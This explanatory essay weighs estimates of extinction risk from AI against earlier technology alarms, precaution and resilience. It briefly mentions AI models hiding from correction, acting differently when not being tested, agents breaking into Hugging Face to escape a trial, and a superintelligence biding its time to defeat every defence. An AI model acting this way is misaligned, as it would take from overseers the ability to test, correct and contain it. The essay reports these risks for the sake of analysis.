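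Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell, who ignored her invitation to the 2023 survey because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people and people eager to be heard. Grace defends the survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, arguing that critics underrate it because they misunderstand its method. Her team's invitation gave few clues about the questions, which should have made it harder for people with strong views on extinction to opt in because of those views.

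A survey at Harvard in March 2026 did not take that precaution. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put nearly the same question to people attending a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median was about 50% before the talk, ten times the figure in Grace's survey, and about 70% after it. Part of the difference from Grace's survey may come from an added instruction to assume that companies develop AI largely unimpeded, and AI had also improved since 2023. But the book's title must have attracted people who were already worried.

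The talk, which Soares gave himself, mostly changed the estimates of newcomers. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, though ten people are too few to conclude much from. A separate survey of AI experts found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with many different goals would pursue the same instrumental goals, and that the least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas. This is probably partly because the arguments convince people who study them, and partly because people who are already worried are more likely to study them.

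Financial interests also make the estimates harder to judge. Hubinger posted his a few weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. Some people called it fear marketing, since a product that might destroy the world sounds powerful. Drake Thomas, who also works at Anthropic, replied that he would burn his shares "in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. But Anthropic also has an interest in telling customers and regulators that its products are safe. LeCun, who thinks the fears are exaggerated, has founded an AI company, and Soares runs a non-profit that works on the danger he warns about. Nearly everyone who knows the subject well has a stake in it, so discounting the people with something to gain would leave few informed estimates.

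### Why nobody can check the estimates

We trust weather forecasters who say there is a 10% chance of rain because they have said it thousands of times, and it has rained on about a tenth of those days. Nobody can build up such a record for extinction, and if it happened, no one would be left to check the forecast. We also learn very little from surviving. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of extinction in the next decade and another gives 0.4%, and we think they are equally likely to be right. After ten years without a catastrophe, our confidence in the second person should rise from 50% to about 53%.

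Forecasters can build a track record on smaller questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts predict that losses from cybercrime by 2031 would be about 52% higher if AI progresses rapidly than if it progresses slowly. We will eventually know the losses for whichever rate of progress occurs. But the tournament showed that someone can be good at such questions without being any better at judging the likelihood of extinction.

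People are also bad at estimating very small probabilities. When the institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as a percentage, they typically answered a few percent. When it showed them examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "one in X", the median fell to less than one in a million. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, doubts that most people who answer the researchers' surveys do a careful risk analysis. An estimate of 5% may therefore mean little more than that the respondent thinks extinction is unlikely but wouldn't dismiss it.

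Even the estimate from the more sceptical group, the superforecasters, would justify a lot of spending on safety if taken at face value. Their median estimate for the chance of extinction was 0.38%. Airlines operate roughly 100,000 flights a day, and if each had that chance of crashing, there would be about 380 crashes daily and few people would fly. It is harder to say whether a 0.38% risk would justify a pause in AI development, which would also delay new medicines. For that decision, it matters a great deal whether the risk is closer to 0.38% or 50%.

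The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed to advise a new institute for AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reasons that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. His arithmetic is right, and the effort is probably worthwhile, but no survey could detect so small a change, so the mathematicians would never know whether they had lowered the risk.

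## How does this warning compare with earlier warnings about technology?

We have no data on how often superintelligence destroys civilisations, but we know how several of scientists' earlier warnings about technological catastrophe turned out. Sceptics point out that the world did not end. Worried researchers reply that in most of these cases somebody paused to check the danger first. Five cases are especially relevant because each involved a fear of something that would keep spreading or growing once it had started.

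### Setting fire to the air

During the Second World War, some of the physicists working on the atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. A nuclear explosion is hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which releases energy. If that energy made the neighbouring air fuse too, the reaction could spread round the world.

Only nuclear physicists could check this, and because the project was secret, they were mostly the people building the bomb. They compared the energy fusion adds to hot air with the energy the air loses as radiation. The fire can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument in Los Alamos report LA-602 in August 1946. For unknown quantities, they chose the values that made the bomb look most dangerous. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, but the smallest ratio was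 only about 1.6. A bomb would have needed a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres to heat enough air to the temperature where the margin was smallest, and the first bomb was a ball about a metre and a half across.

The first test took place in July 1945, and the report came out a year later. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* cites a later account by the physicist Hans Bethe that his colleagues had ruled out the danger by the time of the test. But LA-602 ends by calling for further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory settled the matter more firmly. They found that even if the oceans contained twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as they do, igniting them would take a bomb 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever tested.

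### Gene splicing

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and splice it into another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment, and in July 1974 he and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to suspend certain kinds of gene splicing.

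About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California the following February. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few experiments would have to wait. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into official guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the next few years as tests gave reassuring results. In one test, bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself.

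Gene splicing has caused no known epidemic, and since 1982 people with diabetes have injected human insulin made by altered bacteria. The pause delayed little research, since it lasted months and held up only some experiments. It worked because biologists could test the danger in small steps. Asilomar dealt well with the accidents that people feared in 1975, but it did not address deliberate misuse. The organisers had kept biological weapons off the agenda, and the designers of new viruses use techniques that descend from Berg's.

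### Machines that copy themselves

Joy took his fear of gray goo from the engineer Eric Drexler. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. In his example, if one machine and all its descendants copy themselves every 1,000 seconds, there are 68 billion machines after ten hours. If such machines could live on ordinary matter, as bacteria do, they might consume the living world.

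Nobody could test this by experiment, because nobody had such a machine. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that mechanical fingers would be too fat and sticky to put individual atoms in place. Drexler replied that his designs didn't need fingers, and that living cells already build things with molecular machines.

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix revised the warning. They argued that a molecular factory could use tiny arms fixed in place, like the welding arms in a car plant, instead of machines that roam free and reproduce. The arms would depend on the factory for materials and instructions. A machine that could gather its own materials outdoors would be harder to design and less useful. They still thought someone might eventually build one on purpose, but no longer thought this was likely to happen by accident. The same year, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering judged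 the danger too remote to regulate and worried more about people inhaling fine particles.

So the fear faded without anyone proving that gray goo was impossible. Drexler had found a safer design that would do the same job. Safer designs may also be possible for some uses of AI, since a company that wants a new drug doesn't need an agent that can break into other computers. But many customers want agents because they can act on their own.

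### Black holes under Geneva

Before the Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that its collisions would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Under a few theories of gravity, the collider could make tiny black holes. Only particle physicists could assess the danger, and many of them had waited years for the machine.

Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published the most thorough answer in 2008. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe it as three arguments, each of which matters only if the previous one fails:

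1. Several different theories predict that such a black hole would evaporate almost at once.
2. Cosmic rays have been making the same collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years. If the black holes were stable and electrically charged, the Earth would have trapped some of them long ago. Only neutral ones could have flown straight through, and the physics that would let a black hole lose its charge also suggests that it would evaporate.
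3. If neutral, stable black holes did exist, they would either grow too slowly to matter within the Earth's lifetime or grow quickly. In the second case, cosmic rays would also have made them inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap them. Those stars would have disappeared, but astronomers can see very old ones.

Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider sued in Hawaii and in Europe but failed to stop it. It has run at high energy since 2010 without producing any sign of a black hole.

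### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms, like a left and a right hand, but life almost always uses just one of them. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect it. It is unclear how well it would feed itself, since it could not digest much of the food that ordinary bacteria eat.

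No one has made a mirror organism. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, writes that scientists might make one in 10 to 30 years, and that AI could shorten that time. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that scientists around the world have taken up the warning. Some of the 38 had hoped to build mirror cells themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up a project to do so.

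Even so, scientists disagree about what to give up. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some want to ban the research or at least restrict it heavily. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports near-universal agreement that nobody should create mirror organisms, but finds that preventing it is harder than one might expect. Single mirror molecules are harmless and could make good medicines, because the body is slow to break them down. But a tool for making them in quantity, such as a mirror version of the ribosome (the cell's protein factory), would also be an important part of a mirror cell.

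### How AI differs

| Case | Can known theory settle the danger? | Are small trials safe? | Could it act against correction? | Who gains from going ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the air | Mostly | Yes, but a small explosion reveals little about a large one | No | A government at war |
| Gene splicing | No, but experiments can | Mostly, in sealed laboratories | It could spread and evolve, but not plan | Biologists, patients and drug companies |
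| Self-copying nanomachines | Not yet | Probably, if they depend on supplied parts | It could spread, but not plan | Manufacturers, though a fixed factory would do |
| Collider black holes | Mostly, with help from astronomy | Cosmic rays have already run the trial | No | Physicists |
| Mirror bacteria | Partly | Single molecules are safe, but a living cell may not be | It could spread and evolve, but not plan | Very few people |
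| AI | No | Usually, with today's models | Possibly, by planning and hiding | AI companies, investors, governments and users |

AI has the least helpful answer in three of the four columns. LA-602 could exaggerate the danger at every step and still show that the fire would die out, because physicists knew which forces to calculate. No comparable calculation exists for AI because, as Touzet and colleagues point out, developers have no complete blueprint of a model's logic.

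AI companies also have more to lose by stopping than biologists do. A company that stops could lose its whole business to a competitor, while a biologist who gives up mirror cells loses a research project. The wartime physicists were in the position most like that of AI companies, because they believed they were racing Germany.

People can learn from small trials of AI, which they couldn't do with a black hole that was consuming the Earth. They have used AI models for years, seen many of them misbehave and corrected some of the faults. But trials of weak systems help only if stronger ones behave the same way. Unlike bacteria, AI models sometimes write that they are being tested, so they may behave differently when they are not. AI agents can also escape from a trial, as the ones that broke into Hugging Face did.

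The fact that none of the five cases ended in disaster offers little reassurance. Even if they were a random sample, five cases without a disaster would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a disaster rate as high as 45%. And they can't be a random sample, because if a warning of extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to write about it.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing the collider. The paper argues that such a number isn't robust, because the chance that the calculation is wrong is much larger than the number.

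Ord and colleagues expressed this objection as a formula. A safety report gives the chance of harm on the assumption that its argument is sound. To get the actual risk, one must also allow for a mistake:

risk = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | unsound) × P(unsound).

Here P(harm | sound) is the chance of harm if the argument is sound, and P(sound) is the chance that it is.

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious error. If it does, we think the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. Multiplying these two chances gives a risk of one in ten million from a possible error. That is a hundred times the report's figure, so it makes up nearly all of the total risk, which is also about one in ten million.

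A 1 in 1,000 chance of error is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Physicists make mistakes too, even when lives depend on the answer. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. An earlier collider, in New York, ran for five years before anyone noticed a gap in its safety argument. The argument had relied on the Earth's survival, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. The corrected argument still showed that the risk was tiny.

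The best remedy is to give several arguments that could not all fail for the same reason, as Giddings and Mangano did. If three independent arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in a million. Real arguments are rarely this independent, because the same physicists make them and rely on many of the same theories.

The formula's weak point is P(harm | unsound), which is usually a guess. Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the LHC with an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths. They calculated that even if only 1 in 10,000 such safety arguments were seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They thought nobody had justified such a low figure. That seems too harsh, because a flawed argument can easily have a true conclusion. An error in the third of Giddings and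 Mangano's arguments, for example, would give us hardly any reason to expect a black hole to destroy the Earth.

The same formula works against people who are almost certain of doom. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument pulls very high estimates down just as it pulls very low ones up. Suppose an argument implies a 95% chance that AI kills everyone, but we give the argument only a 20% chance of being sound, and think the risk would be 2% otherwise. Then

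0.95 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.206,

or about 21%. A 20% chance of soundness may sound insulting, but an argument with four independent steps, each of them two-thirds likely to be right, does no better.

The result depends heavily on that judgement. If the argument has a 50% chance of being sound, the risk is about 49%, and if it has a 5% chance, the risk is under 7%. The formula therefore can't settle how worried to be, but it makes extreme confidence hard to defend. Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of survival. To justify that, someone would have to be more confident in an argument about machines nobody has built than in a typical published medical paper, or think doom nearly certain even if the argument is unsound.

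### The record of false alarms

Critics of precaution often say that regulators keep acting on scares that turn out to be unfounded. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, tested this by collecting 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and scientists later had good evidence that the risk was not real.

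In one of the four cases that qualified, the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in 1971 in case a crop disease returned in force, which it didn't. In another, the United States required warning labels in 1977 on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people. In a third, American regulators were slow to approve the use of radiation to kill germs in food.

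The most serious of the four was the swine flu programme of 1976. A new strain of flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. The strain resembled the flu of 1918, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. Officials stopped the programme after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because a rare nerve disease seemed to be more common among them. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases, including six deaths. The epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the flu reappeared, but the official committee never properly discussed this.

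Of the other 84 cases, Hansen and Tickner classed 28 as real risks, including acid rain and the thinning of the ozone layer. They judged 32 still uncertain. In 11 cases, nobody had regulated anything. In the remaining 13, regulators had swapped one risk for another or the critics had looked at only part of the danger. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precaution.

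The evidence is too weak to support such a firm conclusion. If we count only the settled cases, 4 out of 32 were false alarms, or 12.5%. But if all 32 uncertain cases turned out to be harmless, the figure would be 36 out of 64, or about 56%. Cox (2007) also complains in *Regulatory False Positives* that Hansen's team labelled some risks "real" without evidence of actual or potential harm, for instance because regulators had made deliberately cautious assumptions. Hansen and Tickner admit that their categories involve some subjective judgement, and they list every case so that others can check.

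The sample is also unusual, because most of the 88 cases came from a few authors who were looking for examples of overreaction. These authors had every reason to find clear false alarms, which makes the small number of them more impressive. But a list gathered this way can't show how often warnings in general are wrong. Hansen and Tickner also left out alarms that nobody acted on, such as the supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer, so they measured how often governments overreact, not how often scientists do. None of the 88 cases was a warning of human extinction, so the study provides hardly any evidence about how likely the warning about AI is to be right.

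### Precaution and the price of waiting

In Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments endorsed the mild form of the precautionary principle, that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off cost-effective measures against serious harm. A stricter form requires anyone proposing an activity to show first that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strict form forbids every option, because holding back is risky too. For example, it would forbid both approving a new vaccine and refusing it.

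The usual alternative is to weigh costs against benefits by multiplying each possible outcome's value by its probability and choosing the option with the best total. This accounts for the harm from waiting, but it tends to favour whatever is easy to count. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* points out that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and immediate, while the costs of doing nothing are less visible and arrive later. The first credible warning about asbestos dates from 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type until 1999. The agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes much of the opposition to precaution to businesses that would bear its short-term costs and to scientists who demand very strong evidence before accepting that something is harmful. That may be true of asbestos, but patients waiting for a treatment also have good reason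 to oppose delay.

For AI, the largest cost of waiting may be the cures that arrive late. Suppose, very generously, that AI would eventually prevent 50 million deaths a year, most of those that now occur. A one-year pause would then cost 50 million lives. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so the pause would be worth it, counting only people alive today, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than

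50 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.6 percentage points.

On these figures, if the risk is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimate, the pause would not be justified even if it removed the entire risk. If the risk is 10%, removing a sixteenth of it would be enough to justify the pause. If AI would prevent only a million deaths a year, the pause would need to lower the risk by only 0.012 percentage points, and people who accept either estimate might favour it.

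The calculation doesn't show whether a pause would lower the risk. The risk might fall if the year produced good safety research, or rise if less careful developers caught up. The calculation also assumes that delaying AI by a year would delay cures by a year. New drugs must go through clinical trials, so if AI already proposes more drugs than hospitals can test, a pause would cause fewer deaths.

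Some people reject this kind of reasoning because it would let a terrible enough outcome justify any sacrifice, however unlikely the outcome is. If someone threatens to destroy the world unless you hand over your wallet, a calculation of expected harm may favor paying. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the problem is irrelevant to AI because the probabilities researchers give are far from tiny. It compares these researchers with the engineers who warned NASA before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either, and managers still had to decide whether to launch. This is a good reply to anyone who would ignore the warning until the numbers are precise. But the Challenger engineers could point to damaged seals from earlier flights, and NASA could have waited for a warmer day with little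 harm.

### Preparing for things to go wrong

A society could prepare to cope with whatever happens instead of trying to decide how fast AI should advance. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call this resilience and consider it the most neglected defence against AI. They expect AI to transform society and keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the models improve.

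Electricity gives some support to this view. American power stations began selling it in the early 1880s, but by 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines, and that share took about another twenty years to pass half. Owners had to rebuild their factories around the motors before they could gain much from them. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet and argued that safety-critical fields adopt AI slowly.

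Kapoor and colleagues don't regard these delays as reliable protection. They want institutions to reform, for example by finding faster ways to test drugs, and they criticise people who defend existing rules for their own sake. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they expect very capable models to remain widely available. They therefore think a society that relies only on aligned models, or on keeping models away from people who would misuse them, will be unprepared when one causes harm. They also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had produced.

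Some institutions may be moving faster than this account suggests. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core operation of critical infrastructure in the United States, and that its adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. If they are right, we can't count on slow adoption where a failure would do the most harm, and resilience becomes more urgent. A power company can survive a week of AI failures if it has kept staff who can run the grid by hand, but it may not if it has dismissed them.

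*AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That is no evidence against the essay, since a comforting view can be correct. The paper also considers superintelligence too great a change to compare with earlier technologies, and calls for urgent work on governance and alignment. Electricity is a poor guide to AI if machines eventually do the organisational work that slowed its adoption. A factory owner in 1900 needed years to find engineers who understood the new motors, whereas a company can already ask an AI agent to help install another AI agent.

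A more basic objection is that resilience means recovering from failures, which presumes that people survive them and still control enough to rebuild. Recovery might be impossible if AI led someone to discover what Bostrom calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, or if people permanently lost control to a superintelligence.

This limits the case for resilience but doesn't defeat it, because preparation can also stop a failure from growing into one that nobody survives. Sewage monitoring and clean indoor air could contain an engineered disease while it was still a local outbreak, and software with proven security would give a hostile agent fewer places to hide. Unlike a long pause, these measures would be useful even if the fears about AI turned out to be wrong. They would do much less against a machine that understood them better than their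 builders did and waited until it could defeat all the defences at once.
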